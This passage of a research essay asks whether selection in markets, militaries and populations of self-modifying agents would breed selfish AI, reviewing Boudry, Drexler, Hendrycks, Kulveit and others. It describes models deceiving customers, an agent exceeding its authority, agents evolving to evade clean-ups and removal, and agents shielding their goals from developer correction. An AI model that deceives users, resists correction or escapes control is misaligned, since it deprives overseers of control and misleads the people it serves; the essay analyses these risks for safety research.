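A rare fault can escape both testing and market selection. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day. But a customer who assigns 100 tasks a day would meet one only about every three years, so customers' decisions about whether to renew would do little to weed out the fault. The fault could be an ordinary malfunction or a selfish tendency that appears only in unusual circumstances, but the example gives no reason to think competition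 would favour either.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote in their original article that AI systems already show skill at deception under ordinary safety regimes, which makes it harder to tell which ones are safe. Boudry attributes such behaviour to the models' skill at continuing a story, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception lowers fitness. As evidence, he cites Will Rinehart's observation that models have been scoring better on tests of alignment (how far a model does what people intend) and that competition has encouraged developers to build better alignment tools.

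Test scores would improve whether selection was domesticating the models or only filtering out the deceptive ones it could detect. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidate models, 20 are deceptive and a test catches 16 of them. Developers release the other 84, so the deceptive share falls from 20% to under 5%. But the test cannot recognise the four deceptive models that remain, so running it again would remove none of them. If customers preferred those four, their share would grow while the scores stayed perfect. With fixed models, developers at least have time to devise a better test, because the four will not change in the meantime.

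In their PNAS reply, Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives a system leverage over people, especially if the system can act, whether the deception evolved or came from training. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, since its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. A moth with false eyespots on its wings doesn't intend anything either, but its genes become more common if the eyespots fool a bird. Boudry supports this contrast with an argument from Eric Drexler.

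### Does anything select deployed models?

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, compares evolution with machine learning in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026). Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on, so self-preservation underlies all its other traits. In machine learning, selection acts on parts of the development process. Training keeps the weights that reduce errors on a task, and researchers keep the architectures, datasets and training procedures that produce useful systems. None of these steps rewards a system for preserving itself.

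Models differ from organisms in other ways. Dead organisms contribute nothing further to evolution, but training uses information from even a useless intermediate state of a model to find a better one. Many applications also combine dozens of models, each running only when a task requires it. Drexler doubts that such a system contains any lasting individual that could have an interest in survival.

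This is a strong argument against expecting animal-like drives to appear by default in fixed models, but those models still undergo selection. Drexler himself writes that people deploy systems according to how well the systems serve human purposes, and compares the process to animal breeding. Deployment also affects later models. If a model falsely reports that it has finished its work and customers renew because they believe it, the developer earns more and has a reason to base the next model on the same methods. The trait becomes more common even though no running copy gains anything, just as eyespots can spread without any individual moth having to benefit. Boudry's claim that a model's spread doesn't depend on successful deception holds for a single conversation, but it is too strong because it may fail across a product line.

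Drexler expects the danger to come from this kind of selection. Systems that evolve to please people could damage human judgement and independence while doing what people selected them to do. His example is social media algorithms, which developers optimised for engagement and which produced addiction and polarisation. These algorithms had no goals of their own, but they would count as selfish in Hendrycks's terms, because his examples include technologies that increase user addiction. The two writers predict some of the same harms but disagree about whether "selfish" is a useful word for the systems that cause them.

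Drexler also argues that people who fear capable AI must show that dangerous independence arises in every sufficiently capable system, while he has to show only that some designs avoid it. This reasoning works against the claim that intelligence inevitably brings a drive to survive. It is weaker against an argument from selection, because a safe design may still lose customers to an unsafe one.

### Training models to win an audience

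Batu El and James Zou tested a version of that possibility in *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025). They had small language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played audience members and chose the message it preferred. El and Zou then trained the writers on the winning messages and compared their messages from before and after the training.

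The models became more persuasive and less honest, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election setting, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

In these settings, misleading an audience and winning it over went together, as Hendrycks predicts for models that only appear useful. The result doesn't depend on agents that change themselves, because the trained models would have been fixed models if anyone had released them. However, the audience was simulated. Its shoppers never received the product or asked for a refund, which makes $pL$ zero and favours deception from the start. The 188.6% figure is a relative increase, which can look dramatic when the behaviour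 was rare to begin with.

The experiment is weaker evidence about selfishness in the narrow sense. The false claims helped a seller or a candidate, and the set-up did not reward models for staying in use or resisting replacement. El and Zou also selected messages during training, while Hendrycks's argument is about selection among whole systems in a market. Connecting the two would require evidence that real customers keep buying from companies whose models mislead people.

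### When a developer withholds a model

A developer can also reject a variant before any customer chooses it. For example, a company might drop a planned release after finding in internal tests that the new agent does not reliably stay within its authority.

This is close to the weak side-constraint in Hendrycks's story, and here it kept a model off the market. The case fits Boudry and Friederich's account well, since OpenAI found an unwanted trait and gave up a planned release because of it. Testing before release could catch the trait because the model already had it. We don't know whether customers would have rejected the model too. They might have valued whatever else it did well, in which case OpenAI held back a variant that the market would have spread. Withdrawing the model also doesn't change how OpenAI trains new ones. If it reuses the same methods, its testers may have to find the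 same fault again in the next model.

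## Selection among companies and armed forces

Part of Hendrycks's argument would still work if every AI system were the same fixed model. He predicts that companies and countries that resist delegating to AI will lose out to those that embrace it, so the variation in that prediction is among organisations. Suppose two insurers rent the same model. One lets it settle claims alone, and the other has a clerk check every settlement. If the first insurer grows and the second shrinks, people check a smaller share of the industry's claims, although no AI system has changed or replaced another.

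Hendrycks compares AI systems and people as competitors for the same work. He supposes that computer hardware is a million times as fast as neurons, which, all else being equal, would give an AI system the equivalent of 11 days to think for each second a person has. A company could also copy a trained system at will, whereas a new adult takes around 20 years of parenting and schooling. But these advantages have no effect until an organisation gives AI systems work. Companies and armed forces decide how much to hand over, and they may lose customers or wars if they decide badly.

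### Replacement and adaptation

Delegation could spread through an industry because cautious companies close, or because their managers copy less cautious rivals. Social scientists have long disagreed about how much each process contributes to change in a population of firms.

The economist Armen Alchian showed how replacement could work alone in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. If the petrol moves to another road, so does the traffic, even though no driver changes course. An industry of firms that delegate heavily could arise in the same way, without any manager noticing that delegation is profitable. Alchian also gave imitation a large role, as the economic counterpart of heredity. In his account,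 a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest profit possible. A cautious insurer could therefore last as long as its customers were willing to pay for its clerks.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman put more weight on replacement. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they argued that sunk investment, internal politics and legal barriers make organisations slow to change, so populations change largely because some organisations fail and others start. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that selection itself produces this inertia. Organisations survive by performing reliably and accounting for their decisions, which requires them to work in much the same way from day to day. Rebuilding an organisation's core, including its lines of authority, temporarily raises its risk of failure.

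This theory gives Hendrycks mixed support. An established bank may be slow to hand decisions to AI, so a new company that used AI agents from the start could overtake it. But if people prefer organisations that can explain how they reached a decision, the company that has dropped its checks may be the one that fails.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter combined replacement and adaptation in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow routines, such as having a manager approve every large payment. Profitable firms expand, which makes their routines more common, while firms with poor profits search for better routines or copy a rival's. Nelson and Winter called the theory Lamarckian because firms pass on what they have learned and look for new routines when they are in trouble.

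Imitation can spread a practice much faster than replacement can. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms that delegate heavily have 10% of a market and grow 3% a year faster than other firms. If nobody copies them, they need about 74 years to reach half the market. If they have no growth advantage, but firms holding a tenth of the remaining market copy them each year, they pass half in the sixth year.

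Imitation may also be easier to reverse than the closure of cautious firms. Managers who dropped checks to copy a rival can restore them if an accident or a new liability law makes them worthwhile. If the cautious firms have closed, someone has to rebuild their habits of oversight.

### How economists measure the split

Census records that follow individual factories and shops over many years let economists estimate how much of an industry's change comes from each process. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, did this for American manufacturing. They split the growth of an industry's productivity into five parts, with a formula closely related to the Price equation:

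$$\Delta P=\underbrace{\sum_{C}s\,\Delta p}_{\text{within}}+\underbrace{\sum_{C}(p-P)\,\Delta s}_{\text{between}}+\underbrace{\sum_{C}\Delta p\,\Delta s}_{\text{cross}}+\underbrace{\sum_{N}s'(p'-P)}_{\text{entry}}-\underbrace{\sum_{X}s\,(p-P)}_{\text{exit}}$$

Here $p$ is a plant's productivity, $s$ its share of the industry's output and $P$ the industry's average productivity, all at the start of the period. A prime marks a value at the end, and $\Delta$ marks the change. $C$ stands for the plants that operate throughout, $N$ for those that open and $X$ for those that close.

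The within part measures adaptation. The between part is positive if plants that were already above average gain market share, and the cross part is positive if the plants that improve also grow. Entry raises the average if new plants are better than the old average, and exit raises it if the plants that close were worse.

The same formula would work for delegation. In a hypothetical industry, four companies each have a quarter of the market. Two cautious companies leave 20% of their decisions to AI and two bolder ones leave 60%, so the average is 40%. Ten years later, one cautious company has closed, and the other still has a quarter of the market but now delegates 40% of its decisions. The bolder companies still delegate 60%, and have 35% and 25% of the market. A newcomer that delegates 80% has the remaining 15%. The average has risen by 18 points, to 58%. The cautious company's change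 in delegation accounts for 5 points, the growth of one bolder company for 2, the newcomer for 6 and the closure for 5. The average could rise this way even if every company used the same unchanged model throughout.

In the real data, productivity in the average manufacturing industry grew by about 10% between 1977 and 1987, by a measure that accounts for labour, capital and materials. Foster and colleagues attribute 48% of this growth to the within part, −8% to the between part, 34% to the cross part and 26% to entry and exit together. They also try a version that averages each plant's starting and final figures, which removes the cross part and leaves 65% within plants, 10% between them and 25% from entry and exit. This version guards against errors in recorded output, which can make a plant seem to have grown and improved at once. By either method, adaptation within plants is the largest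 part, and entry and exit account for about a quarter of the growth.

In the earlier studies that Foster and colleagues compare, improvement within plants accounts for between 23% and 100% of the growth in this measure of productivity. In their own five-year figures, calculated by the alternative method, it accounts for about half in downturns and 80% in upturns.

In retailing, by contrast, virtually all growth in output per hour in the 1990s came from more productive new shops displacing much less productive ones, according to Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*. *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, an earlier working paper from the same project, reports that 70.3% of the shops in the bottom fifth for productivity in 1987 had closed by 1997, compared with 39.2% of those in the top fifth.

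Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, used the same formula for three decades and found that the balance shifted:

| Share of growth in US retail productivity | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops that stayed open | 20% | 42% | 43% |
| Shops that opened | 53% | 44% | 18% |
| Shops that closed | 27% | 14% | 39% |

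In the first of these decades, though, about four-fifths of the contribution from new shops came from existing companies opening more branches. This can be adaptation within a company, as when a chain replaces an old branch with a modern one, or competition between companies, as when a chain opens standard branches until its local rivals close. Figures from Smith and colleagues imply that the births and deaths of whole companies accounted for about 34%, 16% and 29% of growth in the three decades. Replacement therefore matters in some industries, but Hendrycks doesn't predict how much of the spread of delegation it would cause.

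A highly productive firm doesn't necessarily owe its success to technology, either. Foster and colleagues cite a study in which factories with advanced technology tended to be productive, but adopting it was only weakly linked to becoming more productive. Factories that were already productive may be more likely to buy new equipment. American grocery stores were early users of barcodes and self-checkout machines, yet Smith and colleagues found that their productivity barely grew over the 30 years. Something else may have offset the gains. Still, these cases suggest that a new way of working can spread widely without giving the firms that adopt it much advantage.

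### Armed forces

The United States had about 1.5 million retail establishments in the 1990s, and a large share of them closed within ten years. The world has about 200 states, and a badly run army seldom causes one of them to disappear. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared international politics to a market in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), but accepted that states die far less often than firms.

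Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) qualifies this account. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, although such disappearances have been rare since 1945. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the most danger. Their deaths depended heavily on geography, so they are poor evidence that conquest selects for any particular way of running an army. An army can also survive a lost war, and it may then reform. With so few competitors, chance would have a large effect on which practices lasted.

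Waltz's argument therefore relies heavily on imitation. He claimed that states copy the military innovations of the most capable state, so that rivals' weapons and even their strategies come to look alike. João Resende-Santos tested this in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), a study of Argentina, Brazil and Chile. The three rivals all borrowed from the German army after its victories in Europe, as Waltz would predict.

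Michael Horowitz found less uniform behaviour in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Few navies built substantial fleets of aircraft carriers, even after carriers had proved effective in the Second World War. Other states could ally with a country that had carriers or look for ways to counter them. Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive and if armed forces must reorganise to use it. Software is cheap to copy, so expense might not slow the spread of AI for long, but the need to reorganise could, because officers would have to give up some authority to machines.

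Most armies rarely fight, so they also copy each other on little evidence. In 1881 the United States Army gave its infantry spiked dress helmets in the Prussian style, though the helmets had nothing to do with Prussia's victory over France. A general staff that sees a rival hand decisions to AI might follow before anyone knows whether this wins wars. Fear of defeat can then spread delegation even though actual defeats are too rare to do so. An agreement to keep people in command would need the consent of a few dozen governments at most, which is easier to imagine than an agreement among millions of firms, but those governments would still have trouble inspecting one another's software.

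### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of competition could end human control "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. They say economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product. Companies need workers, the workers spend their wages, and so companies make things that people want.

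AI could undo this arrangement in several steps. Companies that keep strict human oversight become slower than their rivals and lose business. As AI replaces workers, less money goes to wages, and firms have less reason to produce for ordinary consumers. Strikes lose force because employers can use AI instead. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire and makes the takeover more likely.

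Governments also lose their dependence on people. They have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues write that this need encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI also replaced most of its soldiers, it would no longer need a motivated army drawn from the population.

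Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Every AI system in this account could be obedient. One might cut costs at a manager's request, another might draft a law for a minister, and both might shut down when told. The harm comes from what the organisations ask for and from the shrinking number of people they need, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

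Kulveit and colleagues describe one AI trait that spread by a separate route, through training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm from Sydney small, and developers usually suppress such behaviour in commercial products. Their argument about economies and states does not depend on this example.

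### Would people fight back?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this one leave out organised opposition. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society must adapt. In their account, he writes, feedback loops only ever make the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. He expects protest movements, movements against those movements, and countries that adopt AI at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Upheaval might even come before the technology, if enough people expected it and acted on that expectation.

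Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. A government that tried to protect jobs would face companies that were growing richer by replacing workers and could spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The paper also discusses strikes, boycotts and regulation, so Jedlička overstates his case when he says that it describes only feedback that reinforces risk. But the paper treats these mostly as defences that AI will wear down.

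Workers have the most leverage while their employers still need them, and soldiers while the army still does. Opposition that forms before that leverage is gone could preserve some human control through law. People who notice only after losing their jobs can no longer strike. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win.

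### Loss of control without selfish motives

Hendrycks expects people to lose control and the most influential AI systems to be selfish. Competition among organisations supports the prediction about control if delegation gives companies and armies an advantage, or they believe it does, and if resistance fails. It supports the prediction about selfishness only in Hendrycks's broad sense of the word, which can cover even a docile system that takes someone's job. Competition spreads the habit of handing over decisions, and a docile model suits that habit because managers will more readily drop their checks on a system that has never given them trouble. Organisations might also prosper because their agents ignore rules, but then customers are choosing among differing agents, and the selfish trait comes from the agents they choose.

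If a selfish system arises for some other reason, delegation makes it more dangerous. The clerk who used to check the insurer's settlements would also have been the most likely to notice that the model was hiding something. A company that drops its checks to save money may, for the same reason, let its agents keep their own notes and rewrite their own tools.

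## Would self-changing agents evolve toward selfishness?

An agent that keeps its own notes and rewrites its own tools can end up very different from the agent its developer tested. This alone gives it no push toward selfishness. Natural selection supplies a push only if four things are true together:

1. Deployed agents change themselves.
2. The changes affect how far the agents spread, and selfish changes spread further.
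3. New agents inherit the changes.
4. People do not reverse them.

The first three are the Lewontin conditions with the agents as the source of variation, plus a claim about which variants do best. An invented example shows what happens when a link is missing. Each agent has a score for how hard it makes itself to remove, and all agents start at zero. In every round, each agent edits its own notes in a way that moves its score one point up or down, with equal chance. Operators then copy the agents, and each extra point gives an agent 1% more successors. In a large population, the average score changes like this:

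| | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All four links hold | +2.1 | +8.0 |
| Agents change once and then stay fixed | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| The score has no effect on copying | 0 | 0 |
| New agents start from the developer's original | 0 | 0 |
| Operators restore the original every ten rounds | never above about +0.5 | never above about +0.5 |

In the third row the agents still change a great deal. After 20 rounds a typical agent is three or four points from where it started, but as many have gone down as up. This drift could make a particular agent dangerous, but it does not move the population in any direction.

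The first two rows differ because fixed variants have only two possible scores, so their average can never pass +1. Self-changing agents keep producing higher scores. Their scores also spread further apart, and selection raises the average faster when the differences are larger, so doubling the number of rounds almost quadruples the rise.

But the second link can also work in the opposite direction. If each point gave an agent 1% fewer successors, because operators preferred agents they could easily remove, the average would fall by 2.1 points in 20 rounds. Self-change strengthens selection, whichever trait is favoured. Rana and Singh recommend that regulators look for a working chain of this kind in the whole system around a model, because it may not be visible in the model alone.

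### What self-change would add

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that selection in the wild could eventually produce unified agents with an instinct for self-preservation, but only after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". Human developers release new models too slowly to reach that number in practice. Self-changing agents could reach it sooner if they reproduced, though edits to a single agent's memory would not count as reproduction. Agents that left altered copies once an hour would complete a million rounds in 114 years, and agents that did so once a minute would take less than two years.

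Agents could also pass on what they had learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much faster it could make a population adapt. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only one action pays off in each generation. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing an action matches the chance that this action will pay off. If that chance is $p$ and the share is $f$, the growth a lineage loses in each generation is:

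$$R=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Suppose the world changes so that the best share rises from 40% to 60%, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. For everyone else $R$ is 0.081, so the rare type gains about 8% on them per generation and needs roughly 114 generations to match their numbers. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, a population with fixed behaviour took an average of 145 generations to cut its loss to 1% of its starting value. When individuals closed a tenth of the remaining gap by learning and passed the improvement on, the average fell to 22 generations. It fell to 6.2 when each individual also made one altered version of itself before learning, and to 3.9 when each had ten altered versions to choose from.

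Most of this extra speed comes from change within agents, the second term of the Price equation. Learning can also hinder selection. When learning closes only 1% of the gap to the best behaviour per generation, the population takes 223 generations, longer than with no learning. The slow learners soon get so close to the best behaviour that the rare type has little advantage over them and never becomes common.

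An agent that designs its own changes moves toward whatever standard it uses to judge them. Lo and Zhao prove that if the standard is wrong, trying more versions only brings the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. An agent could become selfish this way without any competition. If it kept every edit that lengthened its time in service, it would make itself hard to remove. Keeping the edits its customers liked would instead make it more pleasing, with the risk that it would flatter them.

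The fourth addition is borrowing. Developers can already attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights) to a model, or merge the weights of two models. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to find and reuse code similarly. Besides bacteria, they compare this to cancer, which takes over developmental programs already in the body's genome.

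Plug-and-play parts would let agents combine traits that arose separately. If one agent in 1,000 is unusually good at its job and one in 1,000 is unusually hard to remove, only about one in a million will be both by chance. If agents can copy each other's tools, the combination can appear as soon as one of them copies the right part. An adapter made for one model usually won't work on a model with a different design, though written instructions transfer more easily. Copying also doesn't inherently favor selfish parts, since an agent looking for better accounting software would spread that software.

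### Selection by imperfect containment

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's strongest reason to expect self-changing agents to evolve toward selfishness is their comparison with antibiotics. They argue that unless people remove every unwanted agent, the survivors will be those that can evade removal. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, claims that control selects for escape more strongly than for any other trait.

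If a clean-up removes 99% of ordinary agents, an agent that it always misses leaves 100 times as many successors as an ordinary one. Few improvements in usefulness could give an agent such a large advantage. The clean-up also selects for evasion whatever the agents were doing before, so it could turn a stray but harmless population into one that resists removal.

Imperfect containment can still be better than none. Antibiotics have saved many lives despite resistance. A smaller surviving population also produces fewer new variants for each later clean-up to deal with. And doctors slow resistance by combining drugs, as they do when treating HIV. Suppose two safeguards are combined in the same way, one agent in a million can evade each, and the two abilities are unrelated. Among ten million agents, about ten would evade the first safeguard, but the chance that any agent evaded both would be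 only one in 100,000.

That calculation assumes random variation. An agent that could work out why it was being removed might look for a single change that defeated both safeguards, and then the chances of defeating each would no longer multiply. The antibiotic comparison is therefore more hopeful than it looks if agents change at random, but it may be too hopeful if they plan. In either case, the argument applies only if agents can already spread without permission. If an office deletes an agent from its server and the agent has no copies elsewhere, no variants remain for selection to act on.

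### Tierra's parasites

Selection has produced selfish programs before. More than 30 years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulation of self-copying programs, and gave the programs no goal. The first program was 80 instructions long and copied itself into free memory, and the system introduced random mutations. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbouring program's instead, and they multiplied quickly because they were short.

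Some hosts then became resistant. Next came hyperparasites, which captured the processing time of any parasite that tried to use their code. Programs that cooperated with their neighbours appeared later, and cheats invaded them. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude from such cases that selfish behaviour is the default in an ecosystem with multiplication, heredity, variation and selection.

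Tierra is good evidence that exploitation requires neither intelligence nor a wish to survive. A program became a parasite by losing instructions, which is about the easiest kind of change. This weakens Boudry's claim about the number of generations needed, at least for selfishness in Hendrycks's broad sense. Parasitism evolved in far fewer generations than the millions that a coherent drive for self-preservation may take.

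The step from Tierra to language-model agents is much larger. Ray's programs only had to copy themselves, and nobody relied on them for anything else. People would replace an agent that stopped answering customers' emails, however efficiently it copied itself. Tierra's programs could also duplicate themselves in a few hundred computing steps, whereas a large model takes up many gigabytes and needs expensive chips to run, and random changes to its weights would mostly damage it.

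The parasites also exploited other programs, not people. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that used another agent's account or computing budget to do its own work. How much programs can exploit each other depends on their environment. In AVIDA, a later system, each program had its own protected memory and earned rewards for performing logic tasks. Conflict still arose, and in experiments with hosts and parasites it repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions. But the logic tasks let programs succeed by doing something their designers had asked for, which Tierra did not offer.

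### Evolution inside the machinery

In Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's argument, substrate-needs convergence, the variation arises in the machinery that keeps an AI running. The argument is about a future AI that maintains itself without people, with its own mines, chip factories and power stations. Its parts wear out, so it has to keep making new ones, which differ slightly in their hardware and in the software they store. Variants that do more to keep the machinery around them working, or to get more of it built, become more common.

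In this account, even a single AI with no rivals contains a population of components on which selection can act. Over time, selection would favour whatever the machinery needs, which differs from what living things need. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at around 1,400°C. An AI that began with kind goals might still eventually reshape the Earth to suit its hardware. Landry and Ellen don't think a built-in controller could prevent this, because it would have to detect and correct the effects of all the parts on one another and on the outside world, which are too complex for it to model.

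One objection from readers is that evolution requires some competitors to lose out, not just a feedback loop, and that a single AI under no threat might update its picture of the world without changing its priorities. Another is that computers already copy software almost perfectly and can repair a damaged copy by comparing it with others. A third is that, although some selection would occur, a very capable AI could keep errors so rare that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies.

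Ellen replies that correcting a flipped bit is easy, but that a correct copy can still behave differently in new surroundings. Nobody can check it against every situation in advance. A self-sufficient AI would also have to keep learning, so much of its code would be new, with no original to compare it with. He adds that ruling out evolution would require assuming that none of an enormous number of variants ever had any advantage.

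He is right that some selection is hard to avoid, but the argument needs strong selection. Suppose a hardware variant starts as one part in a million and the AI replaces its parts every five years. With a 1% advantage, the variant takes about 6,900 years to make up half the parts. With an advantage of one in a million, it takes 69 million years. A software variant with a 1% advantage would take less than four years if the AI recopied its software every day. The danger therefore depends heavily on how often the AI replaces or recopies its components and how large the variants' advantages are, and Landry and Ellen have not calculated either of these.

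They nevertheless expect human extinction within a few hundred years at most. They argue that if energy use keeps growing on its present curve, the Earth's surface will be hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. This extrapolation would apply equally to an economy run by people, and it doesn't include an estimate of how strong selection among components would be.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument also starts at a stage no AI has reached. They list self-maintenance as an unresolved threshold, because people still supply the power, repairs and chips. Until that changes, people can interrupt the process by not building more parts.

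### What computer viruses suggest about feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that feral AI could be a grave danger. In his essay on the enchanted brooms, Boudry adds that some AI systems will plausibly go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, and would then be very hard to eradicate. He notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

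Boudry still doesn't expect catastrophe. He considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. A new virus has an advantage until someone recognises it, and some viruses alter their own code to evade antivirus software, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. This has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects security experts to hunt feral AI systems in the same way, with the help of docile ones.

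The comparison is weaker than it seems because, as he and Friederich noted, most computer viruses have no source of mutation. Those that alter their own code mainly change their appearance, and a human programmer has to think of any new method of attack. The decades without catastrophe are therefore evidence about how human defenders fare against human attackers, not against a self-changing agent that could invent new methods.

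In other respects viruses are harder to fight than feral agents would be. A virus can be tiny and run unnoticed on almost any computer. An agent built on a large model needs a lot of memory and processing power, so its owner might notice it from the bills, and far fewer machines could run it. Better hardware and smaller models would gradually reduce this protection.

Boudry also points out that arms races in biology rarely end in permanent victory. Parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, predators seldom kill all their prey, and viruses often become less lethal. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only in a "fast takeoff", in which one system improves itself so quickly that nobody has time to respond.

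Parasites spare their hosts partly because they depend on them. Feral AI would depend on people for as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories, so the comparison is fair for now. It would fail for the self-sufficient AI that Landry and Ellen describe, which would be more like a competitor than a parasite. Boudry concedes one such exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite another. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms, which had no chance to compete.

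Boudry qualifies his point about viruses growing milder in a footnote, which says that selection favours transmission regardless of harm. A virus tends to become milder only if a living, active host passes on more copies. Rabies, the Hungarian institute's example of a simple organism manipulating a more intelligent one, is still almost always fatal once symptoms appear. A temporary outcome can also be terrible, as when the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population before receding. Boudry's argument is a good reply to predictions of extinction, but it is much less reassuring about the damage along the way.

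### Would agents protect their present goals?

A capable agent might limit its own evolution. If it wants to serve its customers, it can foresee that a successor with other aims would serve them less well, so it has a reason to reject any edit that would change what it wants. In 2008, Steve Omohundro included this tendency, along with self-preservation, among the drives he expected such agents to have. An agent could keep a protected copy of its goals and check each new version of itself against that copy. Some of Landry and Ellen's critics suggest a similar design, in which an unchangeable core directs changeable tools.

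This would weaken the first link for the traits that matter most, while the agent's skills could keep improving. In the invented example, if only a tenth of the agents changed their scores in each round, the average would rise by about 0.2 points in 20 rounds instead of 2.1, and if none did, it would not rise.

An agent can protect its goals from change only if it can tell which edits affect them. Present agents don't store their goals in a separate file. An agent's goals depend on its weights, instructions and notes together, and a note such as "the supervisor's approval slows this job down" might look like a tip about efficiency. An agent could accept a hundred edits, each harmless on its own, that together changed how it treated people. A much more capable agent might notice, but the population would first pass through a stage in which agents were less capable.

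Goal protection also doesn't help if the goals are bad to begin with, since it would preserve a selfish agent's goals as faithfully as a kind one's. And an agent that protects its goals from accidental change may also protect them from its developer, which would remove the fourth link's safeguard, people's ability to reverse what has gone wrong. Developers would want an agent that resists drift but accepts correction, and these requirements are in tension.

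A result from Lo and Zhao, which they present as good news, bears on agents that don't protect their goals. In their model, a group of agents that steers toward the wrong target never corrects itself, but a rare lineage that already has the fastest-growing behaviour eventually outnumbers it. They assume that the behaviour that spreads best is also the one people want. If it is a selfish one instead, then by the same mathematics a rare selfish lineage slowly outnumbers the loyal majority, however carefully each loyal agent guards its goals.

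How slowly depends on how much loyalty reduces an agent's spread. In their model, if the majority settles at 55% when 60% would spread best, it loses about 0.5% of growth per generation, and a rival that starts as one in 10,000 needs roughly 1,800 generations to draw level. If loyalty doesn't reduce spread at all, the rival never gains. Hendrycks expects agents that value anything other than their own spread to fall behind, but an agent with another long-term goal could copy itself as a means to that goal, and so might spread almost as fast. Loyal agents would do worst where loyalty means asking permission before they copy themselves, because a rival that doesn't ask can multiply while they wait. People can remove the rival's advantage only by denying both kinds of agent the means to copy themselves.

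## What experiments and incidents show about agents that change

Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of the four-link chain by which self-changing agents could evolve toward selfishness, mostly with a few agents over a few rounds. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents at OpenAI exchanged messages for days before anyone stopped them, and those messages are evidence from outside a designed experiment.

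### What agents can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into four parts that can change in *Your Agent May Misevolve*: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of its steps or the way several agents share a job). Memory is the easiest to change, because any agent that can write a file can leave itself a note. It can also save instructions, often called a skill, for a recurring job and load them next time. Tools take more work to change, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while repairing software.

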